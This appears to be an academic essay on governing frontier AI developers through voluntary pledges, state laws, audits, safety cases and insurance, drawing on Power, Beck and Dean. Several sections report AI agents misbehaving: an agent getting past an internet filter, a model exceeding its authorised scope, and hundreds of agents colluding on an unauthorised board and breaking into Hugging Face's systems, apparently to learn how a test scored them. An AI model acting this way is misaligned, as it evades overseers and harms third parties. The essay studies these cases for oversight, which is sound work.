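Frontier AI developers have accepted the role of the prudent subject. In published policies, they promise to foresee the catastrophes their models might cause, decide how much risk is acceptable, report on their own progress, and in some cases stop work if the conditions they have set are not met. Governments have mostly encouraged this, and a few have begun to require it. The developers therefore look responsibilized in O'Malley's and Garland's sense, but they have far more power than the householders whom the British government urged to fit better locks.

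### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0.

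Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

Some invented figures show what this argument requires. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and two careless ones have a 2% chance each. If the chances are independent, the total is

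1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 4.9%

If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 4.0%. The pause makes things worse only if it pushes each of the others above about 2.5%, perhaps because they take over its customers and no longer have a careful rival to match. The Home Office had a similar question about whether steering locks prevented car theft or merely displaced it. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of how much risk a pause would displace to other developers. Every developer can also make the same argument against pausing, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic accepts this, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers.

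Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. Both involve a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably comes from automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. In a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries it most, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. In April 2026 it clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, but this added no obligation.

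The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the risks other developers already impose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. These checks may matter because an employee who knows the models can spot a weak argument that an outsider would miss. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

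Anthropic also sets its own safety goals and judges whether it has met them. In February 2026, it committed to building a method for finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company compared the two, judged the goal complete on 6 October and removed it from the list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models.

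In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the rewritten policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. Both points are reasonable. Together they show that a voluntary pledge is weak, because a company can withdraw it just when keeping it becomes burdensome, and outsiders can only criticise.

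### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

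Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. It will also hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports and make sure that staff fix any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves.

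The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. The signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

The federal government had earlier relied more on obligation. President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), but developers may choose whether to take part.

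### Companies that stop

Developers have sometimes stopped work at considerable cost. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it suspended part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

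Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often a few months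 apart.

These decisions are good evidence that self-government is more than publicity, since a company that cared only about revenue would probably not have shelved a finished model. It is hard to judge from them how often developers stop when they should, because outsiders hear about pauses but may never learn that a company carried on after a worrying test result. OpenAI and Anthropic also decide for themselves when it is safe to resume.

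### Promises with legal force

California and New York have turned part of this self-management into a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November 2026.

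Laws like these make a company's promises enforceable, but they also give it a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps separate documents for legal requirements such as SB 53. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reproduces criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its scaling policy and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. The fines are unlikely to change this, since Calvin puts Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion, which is 500,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

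Congress could also override the state laws. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have replaced much state law with federal rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, again writing as thezvi, he notes that Amodei has since publicly opposed broad federal pre-emption.

### Householders and AI companies

The argument for calling AI developers responsibilized is that protecting the public from catastrophe is normally a task for the state, but governments have left much of it to private companies and expect them to answer for the result. Its weak premise is that developers are in the position of the people Garland and O'Malley wrote about. The term "responsibilization" implies criticism because it usually describes a state that shifts burdens onto weaker parties, who did not ask for them and may be unable to carry them.

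*Regulating civility, governing security and policing (dis)order under conditions of uncertainty* (Crawford, 2011) describes Britain's anti-social behaviour orders. A court could use one to forbid a teenager to visit certain places or meet certain friends, and breaking the order was a crime. The European Commissioner for Human Rights called such orders "personalised penal codes". SB 53 also subjects each developer to its own code with penalties attached, but the developer writes the code.

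Householders and developers also differ in who suffers if they are careless. A householder who leaves a window open may lose her own television, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would have played no part in building the model. Crawford, following Beck, describes a society that produces risks and leaves individuals to cope with them. With frontier AI, a few companies produce the risk and everyone else would have to cope with it. Asking those companies to take precautions is closer to holding a mine owner responsible for accidents in his mine than to telling a bricklayer to buy his own insurance.

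The concept of responsibilization still describes the position of AI developers, because governments rely on them to prevent a public harm. Powerful firms can take on protective tasks too, as car manufacturers did when they fitted steering locks. A better complaint about developers' role than that the state has burdened the weak is that developers do not yet answer to anyone who can stop them.

### Distance, capture or expertise

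Scholars of governmentality would probably describe these arrangements as government at a distance, in which a state steers how others manage themselves instead of commanding them. Crawford calls the method "regulated self-regulation". The description fits SB 53 well, since California requires each company to have rules and follow them but does not test models itself. It fits the White House accord poorly, because the government chooses no auditor, sets no test and imposes no penalty, and so has little means of steering companies.

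Some of the steering also comes from outside government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

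A less flattering explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its regulators for the rules to serve its own interests. GovAI reports that companies' own frameworks provided a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Calvin says the leaked bill also appeared to set a very high bar for federal officials who wanted to block a model. Amodei acknowledges in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of capture.

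There is also evidence against capture. He now wants regulators who can block both commercial releases and the internal use of dangerous models, which would be an odd request from a company that had captured its regulator. This evidence is not conclusive, because a large company may welcome costly rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, although Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs. Influence alone is also weak evidence of capture, since legislators who want workable rules have good reason to consult the people who build the models.

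A third explanation is that governments delegate because they lack expertise. Even Anthropic has struggled to define its threshold for automated research. It revised the definition in April 2026, partly because readers could not tell whether "doubling the rate of progress" referred to progress in the models, as intended, or to the productivity of researchers. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of improvement into one, so they would improve eighty-one-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic changed the threshold again in July and admitted that it had been difficult to put into practice. A legislature that had fixed such a definition in 2024 would probably have got it wrong.

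Companies' expertise justifies leaving much of the risk measurement to them, though governments can also hire engineers. Companies should not, however, decide how much risk is acceptable on the strength of that expertise. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a model is to escape its controls, but she has no special authority to decide what chance of disaster other people should bear.

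Records of how the laws were drafted would help to separate these explanations. The case for capture would be strong if legislators repeatedly weakened the provisions that would have cost the largest developers most, at those developers' request and without a technical reason. If officials delegate because they lack expertise, they should take over more of the testing and the decisions as they gain staff and access to models. If they gain both and still leave the decisions to companies, a lack of expertise cannot be the whole explanation. Government at a distance requires officials to act on what companies report, for instance by demanding changes or imposing fines.

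The most informative case would be one in which a developer wants to release a model and officials who have seen the same evidence want it to wait. The pauses of 2026 were not such a case, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose them.

### Passing responsibility on by contract

A developer can pass some of its responsibility to deployers (the organisations that build its model into their own services) and, through them, to individual users. From 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy sets stricter conditions for high-risk uses in health, law and finance. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, a person must have the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. When Claude takes physical actions by itself, a qualified person must watch and be able to stop it.

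A bank that uses Claude to assess loans must therefore find someone to review its recommendations. A clerk who has to check 200 of them in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. She may catch an obvious mistake about one customer, but she cannot discover a flaw in the model's training, and she may still get the blame for approving a bad decision.

Responsibility can also move back towards the developer. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) report in *AI Governance through Markets* that some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover certain losses) to keep up sales. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a clinic with two doctors will probably have to accept the standard contract. The clinic resembles O'Malley's prudent subject more than Anthropic or OpenAI does, because its doctors must manage a risk they did not create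 and have little means of examining.

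## Audit and assurance

Doctors in a small clinic cannot examine the AI model they use, so they have to rely on somebody who can. An auditor checks what an organisation claims about itself and reports to people who cannot check for themselves. Accountants call the confidence this gives those people "assurance". Michael Power argued in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997) that Britain had extended audits far beyond company accounts, and that they often gave less assurance than people believed.

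### What auditors check

Power took the financial audit as his model. Shareholders cannot watch the managers who spend their money, so they want an outsider to check the accounts. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a hostile reading of a 1994 essay by Power, summarises his account of how auditing spread. British governments gave public bodies more freedom to run themselves but still wanted central control, and audits seemed to offer both. The new types he listed included environmental, medical, data and intellectual property audits.

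In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argues that people expect more of audits than auditors can deliver. An investor may think that approved accounts rule out fraud, when the auditor has only tested a sample of transactions and formed an opinion. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap and usually treat it as a threat to their profession. Power points out that it can also be useful to auditors, who can charge fees that reflect the high expectations, and to regulators, who appear to be supervising the industry.

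No auditor can look at every payment a large company makes. According to Power, auditors therefore came to check the company's own system of control, such as a rule that two managers must approve any large payment. A standard accounting formula shows why this is attractive:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a serious error remains in the accounts after the audit. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests also miss it. If these are 50%, 10% and 20%, the audit risk is their product, 1%. If the controls missed half of all errors instead, the auditor would have to cut the detection risk to 4% to keep the audit risk at 1%, which means testing many more transactions.

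The saving depends on the controls working as the auditor thinks they do. If the second manager signs everything without reading it, an auditor who inspects only the signatures will not notice. The true control risk may then be close to 100%, which would make the audit risk about 10%, ten times the auditor's figure.

Organisations can make themselves easier to audit by keeping suitable records. Power calls this quality auditability and distinguishes it from accountability. A nurse who spends ten minutes calming a frightened patient may leave no record of it, while the form she fills in afterwards is easy to check. A hospital can therefore become more auditable without its patients or its funders learning much about the quality of its care.

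### Decoupling and colonisation

Power described two ways an audit can fail. In *decoupling*, the audit becomes a ceremony that hardly affects the work. The manager of a children's home might fill in a month of supervision forms on the afternoon before an inspection, and the staff would go on treating the children as they always had. In *colonisation*, the values of the audit displace those of the work. The staff might stop taking children on outings, which produce no record that an inspector wants, and spend the time on paperwork instead.

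These failures call for opposite remedies. Closer inspection might expose the invented forms, but it would probably make the second problem worse. People who call audits both empty and oppressive can be right about different organisations, or different departments of one organisation, but they need evidence from inside to know which failure has occurred.

### The auditor's own risk

Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, distinguishes the primary risk, that the accounts are seriously wrong, from a secondary risk, that the auditors themselves will lose money or reputation. He thought accountants were giving increasing attention to the secondary risk, for example when choosing which clients to accept. The accountancy firm Andersen had recently collapsed after failing to detect fraud at the energy company Enron, and other firms had concluded that a few employees can bring down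 a whole firm.

Power considers this caution rational for each firm, but worries about its effect when the professions, insurers and governments that are supposed to handle risks for other people all do the same. Suppose an evaluator would earn $2 million for certifying that an AI model is safe, and thinks there is a 1% chance of having to pay $500 million if the certificate proves wrong. The expected loss of $5 million exceeds the fee, so the evaluator should refuse the job or sign a more limited statement, perhaps that the developer followed its own procedures. If it signs the limited statement, the developer still gets a certificate, and the public may not notice the change in wording.

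The two kinds of risk sometimes coincide. Power accepts that when a firm's main asset is its reputation, protecting that reputation may be much the same as doing the work well. But reputation also depends on what people happen to notice. In 1995 Shell calculated that sinking Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, at sea was the least harmful way to dispose of it, but drivers still boycotted its petrol stations. A company that learns from such a case may focus on persuading the public about its installations, regardless of their condition.

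OpenAI's warning that its tests give only a lower bound is true, and it also protects the company from blame. To tell whether such a warning is useful or merely defensive, a reader needs to know whether the company acts on it, for instance by adding a margin of safety.

### Thin evidence

Maltby accuses Power of an "aversion to empirics". Power had written that what auditors do matters less than how people use the idea of audit. This let him treat very different activities as instances of one trend, which Maltby mocks by adding a personal trainer's "training audit" and a survey of snacks by Scottish schoolchildren. Her more serious examples come from history. Officials of the English Exchequer were practising a demanding form of audit by the 1170s, long before limited companies existed, so public-sector audits can hardly all have developed from financial audit.

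She also reports that Christopher Hood and colleagues (2004) compared public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically. They suspected Power of selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases because they show the result he wanted to explain. A researcher who visits only hospitals that audits have damaged can describe the damage but cannot tell how common it is or what caused it.

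Maltby ends by questioning the motives of the doctors, academics and civil servants who complain about audits. She hears in their complaints "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". This may be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A surgeon may resent being checked and still be right that a target has made her hospital avoid difficult patients. Maltby's stronger point is that Power's account leaves out the employees and creditors of failing companies. They could have cut their losses if the auditors had warned them, so they have good reason to want audits that work.

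Power began answering his critics in *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts* (2000). In a later article that Maltby quotes, he maintained that evidence of harm from audits existed and was increasing, though he admitted that it was incomplete. He also thought his hypothesis was most interesting where systematic evidence might be hardest to find.

In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds to three criticisms: that he concentrated on the United Kingdom, that he tended to sample on the dependent variable, and that he had no theory of the mechanism by which audit persists. He answers with a model from his earlier paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019). There he starts by asking why audits continue to spread, even where no regulator demands them, despite decades of criticism from practitioners and academics.

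Power's model concerns the audit trail, the chain of records from an activity to the final report. Power argues that people who repeatedly produce such records come to treat them as the facts of their performance, even when they know how much the records leave out. They then start keeping records for new purposes. British universities, for example, have had to report on the social and economic effects of their research. A historian who would once have advised a museum and forgotten about it may now save the curator's letter of thanks, and later expect younger colleagues to do the same.

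This mechanism is plausible, and it answers the third criticism. It answers the other two less well, because a model of how audit could sustain itself does not show how often it has, in Britain or anywhere else. To find out, researchers would have to choose organisations before knowing how their audits turned out.

Power also softened his original verdict. Audits may strengthen a value as well as subvert it, because an organisation can easily neglect a value that nobody records. A company that has never compared how often it hires men and women may sincerely believe that it treats them equally. Once it has to publish the comparison, its managers have specific figures to discuss.

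### Bias audits in New York

New York City made such a comparison compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must put a summary of the results on its website. The main result is an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

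The CV tool's rates of 10% for men and 8% for women give women a ratio of 0.8. American federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination case. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

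Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had students look for these summaries on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have decided that their tool fell outside the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers make that judgement themselves and do not have to publish it. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a missing summary is a violation, which is the problem the title refers to.

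Power's two failures, decoupling and colonisation, both require an audit, so neither describes this case well, because most of these employers had published none. Power expected organisations to change themselves to become auditable, whereas the New York law gives employers a reason to arrange their hiring so that no audit is due. Publishing a poor ratio would also give an applicant's lawyer evidence, while the penalty for a first violation is at most $500.

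The city's enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller examined it in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Their review was itself an audit, and it found problems the department had missed, which counts against the view that audits merely comfort people. The auditors succeeded partly because they repeated the department's work. If they had only confirmed that the department had a procedure for reviewing companies, they might have reported no problems.

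### Safety cases

Auditors of frontier AI models have a harder task, because no ratio shows whether a model is safe. One proposal is for the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to training, before any customer has used the model.

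A safety case begins with a main claim, for example that a model will not reach outside computers during a training run. The developer divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The first might be that the sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, lets through at most one in 100 escape attempts. To support this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300 attempts with no successes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. The second might be that a monitoring program misses at most one escape in 20. If the two safeguards fail independently, at most one attempt in 2,000 succeeds unnoticed.

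An outside reader can challenge each step, asking whether the attempts in the tests were as skilful as those a model might make later, and whether a flaw that lets a model out of the sandbox would also disable the monitor. If it would, the figure of one in 2,000 does not hold and the true rate could be as high as one in 100. This is an advantage over a checklist, which shows that the developer has a sandbox and a monitor but not why they should be sufficient.

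A safety case can still become a formality, because its author knows from the start what it has to conclude. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but an independent adviser had still supported the work.

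Bills such as Illinois's SB 315, the subject of Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), have brought state governments into the auditing of frontier AI developers. Legislators have to decide whether an auditor should determine if a developer followed its published framework or if its safeguards would stop a dangerous model. An accountant can answer the first question from documents and interviews, but the second requires people who can attack the safeguards, and they may be unable to give a confident answer.

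American company law went through a similar change. Power notes that auditors had usually preferred to comment on how managers ran their controls, and hesitated to say publicly whether the controls worked, because they feared being sued. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, required them to give an opinion on whether the controls were effective. Legislators can therefore push auditors to judge whether controls work, although that judgment is much easier to verify for financial controls than for a new AI model.

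### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but belong to an outside organisation. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that month, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match the commitment. The White House accord later that month also provided for outside auditors or evaluators, though each company would hire its own.

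An embedded evaluator could address one of Power's main complaints. An auditor who visits once a year sees records that staff have prepared for the visit, whereas an evaluator who works alongside the engineers can notice that a safeguard has been switched off for a week. But the evaluator could also grow too close to the engineers, who may become friends or future employers, and someone who has helped design a safeguard will find it harder to condemn. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this danger, but each newcomer would need months to understand the systems.

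### The Hugging Face inquiry

The best evidence that outsiders can do more than approve a company's procedures comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

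OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An auditor who checked only the test plan would have found that it provided for isolation. METR could report that this control had failed because it examined what the agents had done.

METR also investigated why the agents had done this. It concluded that their behavior seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test would score them, and less at stealing the answers. Securing the answers better would therefore not remove an agent's reason to investigate the scoring.

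This is good evidence that an outside inquiry can establish unwelcome facts, but weaker evidence that outside auditors would prevent such incidents. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, so METR knew there was something to find. An auditor working before the attack would have had to pick this one test out of the many OpenAI was running. OpenAI also published its own report on the same day as METR, so it is hard to say how much would have stayed hidden without the outsiders.

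The inquiry fits Power's later work better than his early work. In his afterword *Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) writes that digital technology is blurring the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance. *Theorizing the economy of traces* (Power, 2022) proposes to study how organisations constantly produce traces of all kinds. The nurse in the earlier example left no record unless she filled in a form, but AI agents can leave a record of almost everything they do. Few people have the time and skill to read 70,000 messages, so companies will probably use other AI models for much of the reading. An auditor who relies on those models has to check them too, as a new control.

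### Signs of a substantive audit

An audit is substantive if it could have gone badly for the organisation and a bad result would have changed something. A procedure's name does not show whether it meets this test. The "internal control" procedure in the EU's AI Act, for example, lets the provider of a CV-screening tool assess for itself whether the tool meets the Act's requirements.

**Access.** An auditor needs to see the thing itself. New York City's medical examiner developed a program called FST for probabilistic genotyping, which calculates how much better one explanation of a mixed DNA sample fits than another:

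likelihood ratio = P(sample, if the suspect contributed) / P(sample, if the suspect did not)

A state commission approved the program in 2010 based on the laboratory's validation studies. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert read the source code. Kirchner (2017) reported in *Thousands of Criminal Cases in New York Relied on Disputed DNA Testing Techniques* that the expert found the program sometimes left data out of its calculations in a way users might not notice. The laboratory stood by its science. Whether or not the omissions affected verdicts, the validation studies alone had not alerted the defence to them. For a frontier model, comparable access would include versions without safeguards, training records and the results of tests that the developer chose not to publish.

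An auditor's independence depends on who appoints them and who can dismiss them. The cotton companies of nineteenth-century Oldham had many small local shareholders, each with one vote, and amateur auditors drawn from among them. Maltby cites research showing that these shareholders relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers printed. By the end of the century, large investors had bought out the small ones and preferred inside knowledge to audits. An AI evaluator whose next contract depends on the developer is in a weaker position than one a regulator appoints and pays, even if both are equally honest.

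**Power to stop a release.** METR could publish its findings about OpenAI's agents but could not order the company to do anything. An auditor has real power if a developer may not release a model without the auditor's signature, or if a regulator must respond to a refusal. Such an auditor also takes on more secondary risk, the risk of being blamed, and may refuse harmless models to avoid it. The law would have to protect auditors who make honest mistakes, whether they approve a dangerous model or refuse a harmless one.

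**Published adverse findings.** If every company passes, either all of them are safe or the auditors are not looking hard, and an outsider cannot tell which. According to Power, when Section 404 was new, the American securities regulator expected auditors to qualify 20% of their opinions in some way. Even an auditor paid by the company can produce unwelcome results. Maltby mentions that a 1997 Ernst & Young audit commissioned by Nike found lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam. People learned of those dangers because the audit became public. An AI developer can prevent such disclosure by keeping its evaluators' reports confidential.

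## Calculable and incalculable risk

An auditor who doubts an insurer's premiums can compare them with past claims. Ulrich Beck argued that the gravest modern dangers have no record of past claims, so governments that claim to have calculated them are pretending to be in control. Mitchell Dean replied that Beck was confused, because risk is a form of calculation. If Dean is right, governments facing these dangers are still calculating, though not always with statistics, and researchers can study how they do it.

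### Beck's uninsured society

In Beck's account, industrial societies could live with the accidents they caused because they had found a way to pay for them. He told Culver, Egner and colleagues (2011), in *Revisiting Risk Society*, that insurance was "the key answer" to the uncertainties of modernisation. Like Ewald, he gave the example of factory accidents. Insurance also helped the public accept new machinery as progress. Chantraine and Cauchie point out the paradox in this account that mastering small risks allowed industry to take much larger ones.

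Beck thought this system had four pillars: compensation, limitation, security and calculation. In a cotton mill fire, for example, the insurer can pay for the looms, and the fire will burn out before it reaches the next town. The owner can install hoses and extra doors beforehand, and the insurer can work out a premium from a table of earlier mill fires. Beck argued that the worst imaginable accident at a nuclear or chemical plant would bring down all four at once.

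Beck later included climate change, genetic engineering and terrorism among these dangers. *Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006), a lecture at the London School of Economics, listed three features they share. First, they cross borders, and their effects may take decades to appear. Second, their consequences are incalculable, partly because scientists do not yet know what to look for. Third, no sum of money can make up for harm such as an irreversible change in the climate. Beck mentions CFCs, cooling agents discovered about 45 years before chemists first suspected, in 1974, that they were destroying the ozone layer. An insurer in 1930 could not have set a premium for this damage, because nobody had thought of it.

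Beck also proposed that a society has crossed into the "risk society" when private insurers refuse to cover the worst results of its technology. It then lives "beyond the limits of insurability", a phrase quoted in *Governing Terrorism through Risk* (Aradau and van Munster, 2007). This test is attractive because it does not rely on the opinion of protesters. An insurer who believed a power company's claim that its reactor is safe could earn premiums by covering it in full, so the claim looks weak if no insurer will.

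An insurer may refuse to cover a loss because nobody can estimate its probability, because the loss exceeds the insurer's capital, or because customers will not pay the premium. Only the first reason shows that the danger is incalculable, so an insurer's refusal is an unclear test of calculability.

### Dean's argument

Dean's chapter in Lupton's collection rejects Beck's contrast between calculable and incalculable risk. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

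1. Risk is a way of putting events into a calculable form. It is not a property that a reactor has before anybody analyses it.
2. People calculate in many ways, and some of these are qualitative.
3. An event that nobody has put into any such form is therefore not yet a risk, and "incalculable risk" is a contradiction in terms.
4. It follows that nobody can define an age by its incalculable risks, or contrast it with an earlier age whose risks were calculable.

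To support the second premise, Dean distinguishes four kinds of risk rationality, or ways of reasoning about risk. *Insurance risk* is the kind Ewald described. *Epidemiological risk* also uses rates, but to reduce illness and death, as officials did with smallpox. *Case-management risk* relies on the interviews, notes and files of professionals who judge whether a particular person is in danger or dangerous. *Comprehensive risk management* combines several methods. The French system GAMIN, which used computer alerts and home visits, is probably an example.

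Case management is the most important of the four for the argument. A social worker who writes "high risk" in a file may have no statistics about similar families, but she has still turned a confused situation into something a committee can act on. Aradau and van Munster similarly write that people have often made risks "calculable" through knowledge that is neither quantitative nor scientific.

The list also shows that Beck's test is narrow, because it covers only insurance and misses other ways of governing a danger. A town beside an underinsured chemical works may still have a cancer register, factory inspectors and an evacuation plan. O'Malley objects on the same basis that Beck treats risk as a single thing, and Aradau and van Munster quote his advice to look instead at "the variety of ways in which catastrophe risks are already being governed".

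Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, adds that Beck treats a few spectacular examples as representative of all risk. Nuclear accidents, genetic technology and environmental damage differ greatly from one another, and all three differ from smoking or car crashes, for which there are plenty of figures. Mythen's objection is a good reason not to call ours a "risk society" based on these examples, but the risk of a nuclear accident is still hard to calculate.

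### Terrorism insurance after 11 September

Beck thought the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he compared with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, confirmed his claim about insurers. The American insurance market's initial response seemed to support the claim. An official of the General Accounting Office, which investigates spending for Congress, testified that insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) had decided that terrorism was "not an insurable risk at this time".

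Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, studied what the insurers did. They found that the system had compensated the losses from the attacks reasonably well, despite some difficulties. The industry and the government then rearranged the market so that many customers could keep buying terrorism cover. Insurers had no reliable statistics on such attacks. Aradau and van Munster, who draw on this study, write that insurers relied on speculation and gambling instead of probability and severity.

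The prices show how uncertain insurers were. After the attacks, one customer could get only $150 million of cover, for which insurers wanted $6.9 million a year, as Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2005) report. Dividing the premium by the cover gives

6.9 / 150 = 4.6%

At this price, and ignoring costs, the insurers would break even if an attack caused a total loss about once every 22 years. No record of attacks could have confirmed that this was the right rate. The insurers presumably charged extra because they did not know the risk, and may have added more because a frightened customer would pay it. Ericson and Doyle note that such uncertainty can bring insurers windfall profits as well as catastrophic losses.

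Congress intervened in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. According to *Policy Watch*, an earlier article by Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, the programme provided up to $100 billion of commercial cover, with the federal government and insurers sharing the risk. The Act described the federal help as temporary, meant to give the industry time to build a private market. It was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress has renewed it several times.

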